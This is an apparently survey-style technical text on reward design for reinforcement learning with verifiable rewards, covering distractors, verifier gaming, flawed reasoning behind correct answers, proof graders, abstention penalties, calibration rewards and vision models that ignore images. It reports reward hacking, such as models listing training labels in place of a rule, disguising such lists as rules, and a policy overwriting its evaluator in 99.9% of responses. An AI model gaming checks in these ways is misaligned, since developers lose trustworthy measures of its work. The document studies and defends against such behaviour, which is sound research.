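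The team trained two models with GRPO on versions of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They measured the strength of a distractor, or wrong option, by how often a model picked it when answering wrongly. The table shows accuracy on ten-option test questions, with distractor strength measured on the model being trained.

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
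|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |
| Four options, random distractors | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, expanded to ten by the model itself | 56.1% | 50.7% |

Weak distractors did the most harm. When trained with them, the policy soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, and its responses became shorter. Choosing the strongest distractor instead of a random one gained less than a point, so avoiding weak distractors matters more than finding the strongest.

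Models generally did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options, and accuracy fell as the difference grew. The drop in accuracy from training on two-option questions therefore reflects an unfamiliar test format as well as easier guessing during training.

Guo and colleagues then built a procedure that repeatedly replaces a question's weakest distractor with a newly generated one if the policy chooses the new one more often. They applied it to medical questions and compared it with three ways of making the same questions open-ended. On five medical tests, Qwen2 averaged 42.6% with the new distractors and 40.9% with either the best conversion or the original questions. Llama averaged 51.9% with the new distractors, 50.9% with the best conversion and 49.5% with the original questions.

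Better distractors therefore beat conversion by 1.7 points and 1.0 point. However, most of the tests were multiple-choice, which favors a model trained in that format. On PubMedQA, which the team treats as a short-answer test, conversion worked better for Llama (up to 78.8% against 77.6%), while the new distractors worked better for Qwen2. Developers have less reason to keep the multiple-choice options if their model will be used for open questions.

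The effect on spurious rewards was clearer. According to a judge model whose verdicts were checked by people, the new distractors reduced the rate of spurious rewards from 26.0% to 11.0%. Going from two options to ten reduced it from 24.1% to 9.5%. The procedure took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. A generated distractor can be another name for the correct answer, such as vitamin B1 for thiamine, so the team used a separate check to remove such options. At least one appeared in 4.4% of 5,000 questions.

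### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

Open-ended answers make blind guessing much harder, but a policy can still find a shortcut if the checker tests less than the task requires. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car."

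The usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. A model can pass without giving a rule by listing every eastbound train ("train0 is eastbound" and so on), but the list is useless for classifying a new train. A better checker can catch this because the list, unlike a lucky guess, is a false positive.

Helff and colleagues' stricter checker changes the names of the trains and cars but keeps their properties, such as color, and then retests the same response. A rule about red cars still passes because the colors haven't changed, but a list that mentions train0 fails. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest tier.

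| Model | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on 250 hard puzzles | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hard puzzles. A checker that tested only the labels would have marked it correct on about 77% of them and GPT-5 on about 50%, reversing their true order.

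With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini found more real solutions but also took more shortcuts. Of the hard puzzles it failed to solve properly, it took shortcuts on about 9% at medium effort and about 42% at high effort. Some responses presented a list of specific cars as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or ... car10_1." Helff and colleagues suspect that training encouraged concealment, but the prompt asked for a rule, so the model may have just put its list into the requested form.

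The comparison between OLMo versions suggests that longer training can produce shortcuts, since OLMo-3.1 had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3. But 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles is few, and this is only one pair of models. The team also found no shortcuts in models it believes were trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, but it had to infer how OpenAI's models were trained, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either.

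In a controlled experiment, the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the label checker and one with the stricter checker, and scored both copies with both checkers throughout. In the label-checker run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the stricter score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the stricter-checker run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used one model and one kind of puzzle, but it isolates the checker as the cause of the gap.

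The same idea applies wherever a developer can change the details of a problem without changing what counts as a good solution. For code, this means running the program on inputs the policy has not seen, so that the policy cannot hard-code the expected outputs. The policy must also have no access to the tests. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a policy that could overwrite its evaluator did so in 99.9% of responses, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct.

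### How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

Changing the inputs helps little when the answer is a single number, because a response with the right number passes however the model reached it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) describe a model that had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It mistook the region for a flat square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied this by an unexplained 1/8 and got the correct answer, 32.

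Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are common. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in mathematics responses with correct final answers. It flagged 20–40% of these responses from three models before the paper's own training. On a benchmark with known errors, 85% of the responses Qwen3-32B flagged were flawed, and it caught 91% of the flawed ones. If it did equally well here, a measured share of 30% would mean a true share of about 28%.

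The rate of unreliable reasoning among correct responses depends heavily on the type of answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the judge flagged 15.5% and 10.9% of a 32-billion-parameter model's correct responses on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers, and 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. People who read 20 correct responses from each test found unreliable reasoning in 4 and 1 from the two AIME years and 10 from GPQA-Diamond. These samples are small, but they also show a higher rate on the multiple-choice test.

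Researchers disagree about whether training reduces the problem. Ding and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. They had expected a decline, because flawed reasoning was rarer on problems that a model solved more reliably. Wen and colleagues found that the share with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps in a 32-billion-parameter model. After 180 steps, that model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct responses still had flawed reasoning. On harder problems, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound reasoning. Both results can be right, because the two teams used different models and judges.

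Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the trend also depends on the problem. They studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time but for which it earned at least one reward during training. The model learned roughly half of these, and its success rate on the rest stayed below 10%. GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5. The ratings rose considerably on the problems the model learned but stayed low on many of the others.

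The gap remained even when the team arranged for every group of eight to contain exactly one correct response, reusing earlier ones if necessary, so a shortage of correct responses did not explain the failures. Lucky answers are plausibly part of the explanation, since reinforcing an accidental route to 32 doesn't help the model find the volume next time. The signal from a group with both right and wrong answers is therefore not always useful.

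Training can also remove the connection between the reasoning and the answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. At some checkpoints, it wrote only the final equation. When the researchers forced it to write out its reasoning, that reasoning had 84.5 times as many flaws as the reasoning of a version that normally explained its work. Shortcuts appeared in 13.3% of correct answers when the model had settled on its answer early, compared with 6.2% when its confidence had grown gradually.

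The final answer can contradict the reasoning. *AutoRubric* (2025), which trains models on questions with images, describes a response that derived z = 11 and then chose the option for 12. Comparing the reasoning's conclusion with the submitted answer catches this mismatch, but it doesn't catch an invalid step when the two agree. Models that work with images can also take the shortcut of answering correctly without using the image.

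### Checking proofs

DeepSeek, the company that popularized final-answer rewards, has since argued against relying on them in mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that a correct answer can come from faulty logic or errors that cancel out, and that many tasks, such as proving a theorem, have no final answer to compare. They add that models trained with final-answer rewards still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws.

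Their alternative is a language model trained to grade proofs. It lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. During training, the grader earned more reward the closer its score was to a human expert's. The grader could therefore also reach a right answer by bad reasoning, giving a flawed proof the correct score while citing errors that did not exist.

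The team therefore trained a second grader to check whether the cited problems were real and justified the score. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the first grader's analyses, as measured by the second grader, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the first grader's scores less accurate.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. If it follows the required format, its reward is

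0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly identifies the flaws and 0 if it claims that the proof is complete. A complete proof that the model assesses accurately earns 1. This scoring rewards the model for admitting errors and rewards it more for fixing them.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using extensive computation that included grading each candidate proof 64 times. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the trained grader. The team did not train the same base model on final answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the reward.

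Formal proof checkers such as Lean don't need a learned grader, because the model writes its proof in a programming language and the software verifies every step. The weak point is the translation of the problem into a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi explain that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. An audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. In a system that automatically translated answers into formal statements, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. Formal checking also can't help with questions without a precise mathematical form, such as most medical ones.

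### Rewards for steps

A *process reward* scores the reasoning, either along with the answer or instead of it. It addresses the problem directly, but it gives the policy more ways to raise its score without reasoning better. Ding and colleagues tried a reward equal to the share of steps that were correct before the first error. The policy learned to skip uncertain steps. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled, and the reasoning had larger gaps than before.

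Other process rewards have failed in different ways. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model trained only on a process reward wrote longer and often contradictory reasoning, and the measured validity of that reasoning fell from 0.56 to 0.22. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose process reward rose during training, but 43% of the gain vanished when the researchers rephrased its responses, which means much of the gain came from style. In another project, using a process reward model to score whole responses lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. Some of the labels used to train such models are also wrong, including about 20% of those in PRM800K, a well-known set of labeled reasoning steps.

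The more successful methods keep the accuracy reward and use the process score only to distinguish between correct responses. Ding and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the GRPO advantages for two invented groups of eight responses.

| Response | Early in training: 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Later: 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong |
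|---|---|---|
| Correct, sound reasoning | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| Correct, flawed reasoning | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning get a positive advantage while wrong responses outnumber sound ones, and a negative advantage after that. The team wanted this switch because such responses seemed to help early in training. In a preliminary test that scored these responses as wrong from the start, the model learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate than with the ordinary reward.

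A small model trained to find the first error supplied the process score and added less than 20% to the training time. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 42.4% on the 2024 mathematics examination, compared with 38.9% with the ordinary reward. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on that examination and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 one. Qwen3-32B both labeled the error finder's training data and judged the reasoning for these figures, so part of the drop could come from the policy learning to produce reasoning that Qwen3-32B labels as correct. Human readers also found fewer flawed responses, 9 out of 60 instead of 15.

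Tan and colleagues likewise compare process scores only among correct responses. Their method did better than ordinary training in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks, which is unlikely to be chance. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) instead scores each solution against criteria written for that problem. This reward reduced "miracle steps", which are jumps to a correct result that no earlier step justifies, by 71%. The share of 2024 examination problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. For another 21.3% of the problems, the model still reached the right answer only through reasoning that failed the check.

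Process scores have helped least on multiple-choice questions, where flawed reasoning is most common. Ding and colleagues' reward lowered the share of flawed reasoning on GPQA-Diamond only from 45.7% to 42.0%. They had trained on mathematics problems, so the error finder had never penalized a policy for guessing among options. A natural next experiment would be to combine such a penalty with stronger distractors. The distractors would make guesses fail more often, and the penalty would reduce the reward for guesses that succeed.

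## Stated confidence and the option not to answer

A model that is unsure of an answer does less harm if it says it is guessing, and less still if it says "I don't know" instead. The ordinary accuracy reward gives it no reason to do either. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so even guessing a birthday at random from 365 days earns more on average than "I don't know".

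The reward also does not depend on stated confidence. If the reference answer is 12, "certainly 14" and "possibly 14" both earn 0, so sounding certain does not lower the policy's reward. The reward therefore does not favor *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states a confidence of 70%.

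When wrong answers and abstentions earn the same reward, GRPO also gives them the same advantage. In a group of eight responses with one correct answer, four wrong answers and three that say "I don't know", the seven without a correct answer each get an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly.

### The abstention threshold

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best choice. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. Answering then earns, on average,

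p − (1 − p)L

This is above 0 only when

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. With L = 3, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

A developer can get the same effect without negative rewards by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, L/(1 + L) for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The two schemes differ only by a shift and a scaling, so GRPO computes the same advantages for both.

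### The argument that grading sustains hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models still *hallucinate*, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. The argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining leaves errors. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never cannot tell it from the other 364 dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.
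2. Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". This was true of nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined.
3. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.
4. Developers tune and select models by these scores.

The team concludes that models keep guessing because guessing wins, and that extra hallucination tests will not help while the main benchmarks reward it. Their remedy is to state a penalty in the questions of existing benchmarks. (The paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

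The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's responses were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that greater accuracy will not eliminate hallucination, because some questions have no answer a model could find. The proof about pretraining does not imply that hallucination is inevitable, because it covers models that match the statistics of their training text, and later training can teach a model to abstain.

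The fourth premise is the weakest. Neither version measures how much benchmark scores influence training, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy. A right-or-wrong training reward also favors guessing regardless of how leaderboards score answers, so new benchmarks might change little if the reward stays the same.

Models may also not respond to a stated penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose points for a wrong answer, and varied the penalty from 1 to 100 points. On school mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and their error rates hardly changed as the penalty rose.

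In the *Nature* version, models responded more to stated penalties on SimpleQA. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models tested scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Models may recognize a missing fact more easily than a faulty derivation, which would explain the difference between the studies. In both studies, the models were still overconfident when given only instructions.

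The same experiment tested whether stated penalties would make a remedy for hallucination more attractive to developers. Under the remedy, the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 under ordinary grading, but raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55 with a stated penalty of 1. The remedy also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the team had replaced abstaining with choosing the better of the two answers.

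### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues included the penalty in the training reward. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% of its responses were wrong. It had also learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones, abstaining on 5–10% of the easy ones and 60–95% of the hard ones.

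They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the harder problems in MATH. The table shows three of the resulting models, with scores calculated from the paper's results.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
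| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each of these models scores best at the penalty it trained with. Of the five penalties the team tried on MATH, this held for three. At the other two, models trained with neighboring penalties had close scores.

The penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and reduced correct answers by only one point. Compared with the model that always answers, it lost about one correct answer for every five errors avoided. At a penalty of 10, the model lost three correct answers for every error avoided. That is still worthwhile when an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not for most everyday uses.

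When a model abstains, a system can also pass the question to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the most cautious model first, then to the next, until one answered. This gave 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem.

### When models abstain too often

At a penalty of 20, the model trained on logic puzzles ended up abstaining on all of them. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is right more than 95% of the time, which is rare early in training. A model that always abstains then never gets the rewards that would teach it to solve more puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but this fell to 10% by step 300.

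Mild penalties can also lead to too much abstaining under GRPO. *KARL* (2026) traces this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If a fraction f of such a group abstains, each abstention gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). The same formula applies to well-formed wrong answers in an all-wrong group, and here too the size of the penalty cancels out. Groups of wrong answers and abstentions therefore push the model toward abstaining just as strongly after a developer lowers L.

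*TruthRL* (2025) tracked the two sides of this process. Abstentions became more common in groups with no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one. The exact condition depends on the penalty. If a group has c correct and w wrong answers, an abstention gets a positive advantage when

c/(c + w) < L/(1 + L)

GRPO thus compares the threshold with the success rate in the group, which is a poor estimate when few responses attempt an answer.

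Suppose L = 0.25, so the threshold is 20%, and the policy is right 30% of the time when it answers, so it should answer. If six of eight responses abstain, both remaining answers are wrong in 49% of such groups, and each abstention then gets an advantage of +0.58. The advantage is −0.27 if one answer is right and −0.58 if both are. The average is +0.12, so the policy learns to abstain more. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update would correctly discourage abstaining.

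GRPO can also encourage answering when the penalty should discourage it. This happens with L = 3, the same number of abstentions and a 70% success rate, which is below the 75% threshold. A developer who wants the penalty to have its intended effect therefore has a reason to leave out the division, as Mohamadi and colleagues did by using a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO.

Another remedy is to adjust the reward for abstaining based on the other responses in the group. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses those responses to estimate how confident the policy is on the question. This method beat a fixed three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy. That is barely more than half, so the fixed reward remains a reasonable first choice.

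### Choosing the penalty

In principle, the penalty L should reflect how much a wrong answer harms the user relative to how much a correct one helps. If a correct answer saves a user ten minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty, L should be 3. But the harm and benefit vary by question and user. As the *Nature* version points out, an invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a false capacity limit for an elevator.

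The best penalty for training may also differ from the actual harm an error causes, because a large penalty can stop the policy from attempting problems before it has learned to solve them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. It also found that carefully teaching abstention by imitation first can help. A developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, while tracking abstentions separately on easy and hard problems.

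A single model that adapts to any stated penalty would avoid having to choose one penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one by varying the penalty and including it in the prompt. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but the effect was weak, and it did not match the models that were each trained for a single penalty.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The other way to postpone the choice is to have the model give an answer together with a confidence, so that each user can apply a different threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). After reasoning and answering, the model writes an analysis of what might be wrong and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

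R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81. At a confidence of 0.2, the rewards are 0.36 and −0.04, respectively.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best policy reports its true chance of success. Its average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A policy that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.27 if it reports 90%.

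RLCR does not train the model to abstain. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average, more than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The model therefore keeps attempting hard problems and states low confidence in its answers, which avoids the loss of exploration that an abstention reward can cause.

### Why the scoring rule matters

The Brier score is one of many *proper scoring rules*, which all make honest confidence the best report. They do not all preserve the incentive to be right. With the logarithmic score, a correct answer earns 1 + log q and a wrong one log(1 − q). Honest reporting then earns

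p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Average reward, Brier | Average reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if it is given with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic score, an honest attempt earns less than this on average when its chance of success is below about 65%, because the expected penalty for uncertainty is then larger than the expected reward for being right.

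Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which each of five outcomes has an unknown probability. The model sees up to five draws and must predict the next one. It may also answer −1, which is always wrong, and state a confidence of 0. After training with the Brier score, a 7-billion-parameter model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. After training with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it 0% accuracy and perfect calibration.

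The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy there, against 62.1% for the Brier version. One likely reason is that the game's prompt suggested the losing answer, whereas a policy would rarely try such an answer on ordinary questions.

The Brier score is safe only if the accuracy reward is large enough. If a correct answer earned 0.5 instead of 1, a model that reported its confidence honestly would earn p² − 0.5p on average, where p is its chance of being correct. This is negative for any p between 0 and 50%. With no accuracy reward, Damani and colleagues' model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

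### Accuracy and calibration after training

The main experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and used GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. One set of models trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer removed to create uncertainty. Another set trained on 15,000 mathematics problems.

The team measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers. A calibration error of 0.37 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average. The table also includes an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second model of the same size learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The table reports the better of two versions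 of this method.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: accuracy reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
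| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: accuracy reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: accuracy reward and second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by at most one point on the trained tasks and greatly improved calibration. On other tasks, its calibration error was about half that of ordinary training but still above 0.2, which is too high for a user to rely on a stated confidence of 80%.

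Ordinary training reduced calibration error on the trained tasks, mainly because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already too high. The error increased on tasks where accuracy improved little. On HotpotQA, the model trained on accuracy alone stated a confidence above 90% for nearly every answer, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

That model had not been trained to state a confidence, so the fairer comparison is with the second model. RLCR was slightly better on HotpotQA and needs only one model. In mathematics, the second model was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, against 67% for RLCR.

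Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, and used fewer than half as many tokens. The benefit was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with ordinary training.

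Calibration results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's test of GPT-4, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, judged by the probabilities it gave the options. Damani and colleagues' base model was badly calibrated when it had to write its confidence as a number. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then used option probabilities to test its calibration. The calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance.

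Neither stated confidence nor abstention has been shown to be better, because each group of researchers tested the other's method on unfavorable terms. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining and measured a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, but they had to forbid it to abstain to measure its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with an RLCR-style model that answered only above a confidence threshold. Their models scored higher at every error penalty above zero, but each of their models had been trained for a particular penalty. A developer who knows how heavily to penalize errors can therefore train for that penalty directly, while one whose users' needs vary will find stated confidence more useful.

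All of these training experiments used text. The formulas apply equally to a vision model, but its confidence would also have to reflect whether it could see the relevant detail. The vision models that learned to refuse harmless questions suggest that a reward for not answering can also teach a model to ignore the image.

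## Images and video: answers earned without looking, and credit for near misses

A model can ignore the image in a question and still earn the accuracy reward, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Many geometry problems state most of the lengths and angles in the text. Multiple-choice questions allow guessing, and some questions have a likely answer, such as "yellow" for the color of a banana.

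Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much this matters by testing a 3-billion-parameter vision model with and without the images. They corrected for guessing:

share kept = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the model scored 49.3% with the images and 40.9% without them, while random guessing would give 37.7%. It therefore kept 27% of its above-chance accuracy without the images. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, it kept 66%. If the chance score is not subtracted, the ratios are 83% and 85%, which makes the two tests look about equally easy to answer without images.

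### Training on gray canvases

The team then trained the model with GRPO for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with drawings. They froze the vision encoder, which turns an image into input for the language model. Four versions of the training differed only in what accompanied each question. The table gives accuracy on new problems, calculated from the average gains over three runs.

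| Shown in training | Accuracy, real test images | Share of the real-image gain | Accuracy, gray test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 17.5% | | 9.0% |
| Real image | 41.3% | 100% | 10.9% |
| Text derived from the image | 34.6% | 72% | 11.4% |
| Nothing | 31.2% | 57% | 10.5% |
| Gray canvas | 30.0% | 52% | 10.4% |

Training on blank gray canvases produced about half of the gain from real images. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it produced 78% (95% interval 64–92%). The models trained this way still needed images at test time, and their accuracy collapsed without them. Blind training probably strengthened skills that help with any geometry problem, such as completing a derivation, which the model then applied to drawings it could already read. Learning the answer format explains little of the effect, because the two blind versions still achieved 51% and 54% of the real-image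 gain on the 497 questions for which the model had given a readable answer before training.

A higher score on an image benchmark is therefore weak evidence that training has improved a model's visual perception. The gain over a model trained on gray canvases is a better measure of what the training images contributed.

### A test with twin images

To separate the skills involved, Ye and colleagues built pairs of images that differ in one fact. In one example, a plot contains eight labeled points, and the task is to find the x-coordinate of the lowest one. In the first image, the lowest point is K8 at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second, K8 is at (6, −1) and everything else is the same, so K8 is still the lowest point but the answer is 6.

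A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores the image and always writes its most probable answer gives the same number for both. It could be right on one image, which would give it an ordinary accuracy of 50%, but its pair accuracy is zero.

The same plot can test three skills. If an arrow marks point K8, the model only has to *read* its coordinate. If the question names K8 but no arrow marks it, the model must first *locate* it. If the question describes the target only as the lowest point, the model must *find* which point that is.

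After training on Geometry3K, the 3-billion-parameter model improved at reading marked values by 14.3 points with real images and 13.8 with gray canvases. Its score for locating named points changed by +1.8 with real images, too little to distinguish from zero, and by −2.8 with gray canvases.

Longer training made locating worse. In two runs of 400 steps with real images, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but pair accuracy for locating rose slightly at first and then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%, below the model's 45.5% before training. These runs also trained the vision encoder and used unfiltered problems, so their length may not be the only cause of the decline.

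Some of the lost skill seems to come from habits the models didn't learn from the images. Three models trained on gray canvases each failed 45–51 pairs that the original model had solved. All three went wrong on 40 of the same images and gave identical wrong answers on 39. For 29 of those, at least one model trained on real images also gave the same wrong answer. But the decline isn't inevitable, since the 7-billion-parameter model in the shorter comparison gained 3.5 points at locating when it trained on real images.

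### Tasks that require looking

To fix this, Ye and colleagues kept the reward and changed the problems. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting exactly one answer between the tags. The new training set had 2,880 prompts about plots with 8 or 12 points. Some prompts asked for a coordinate of a point described only by a relation, and others asked for the label of such a point.

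The training set included both twins of each scene as separate prompts, each with its own group of five responses. Suppose the policy ignores the image and answers −1 half the time and 6 half the time. Responses that answer −1 get positive advantages on the first image and negative ones on its twin. Answering −1 more often would therefore increase the reward on one image and reduce it equally on the other, so the policy can earn the full reward on both only if its answer changes with the image.

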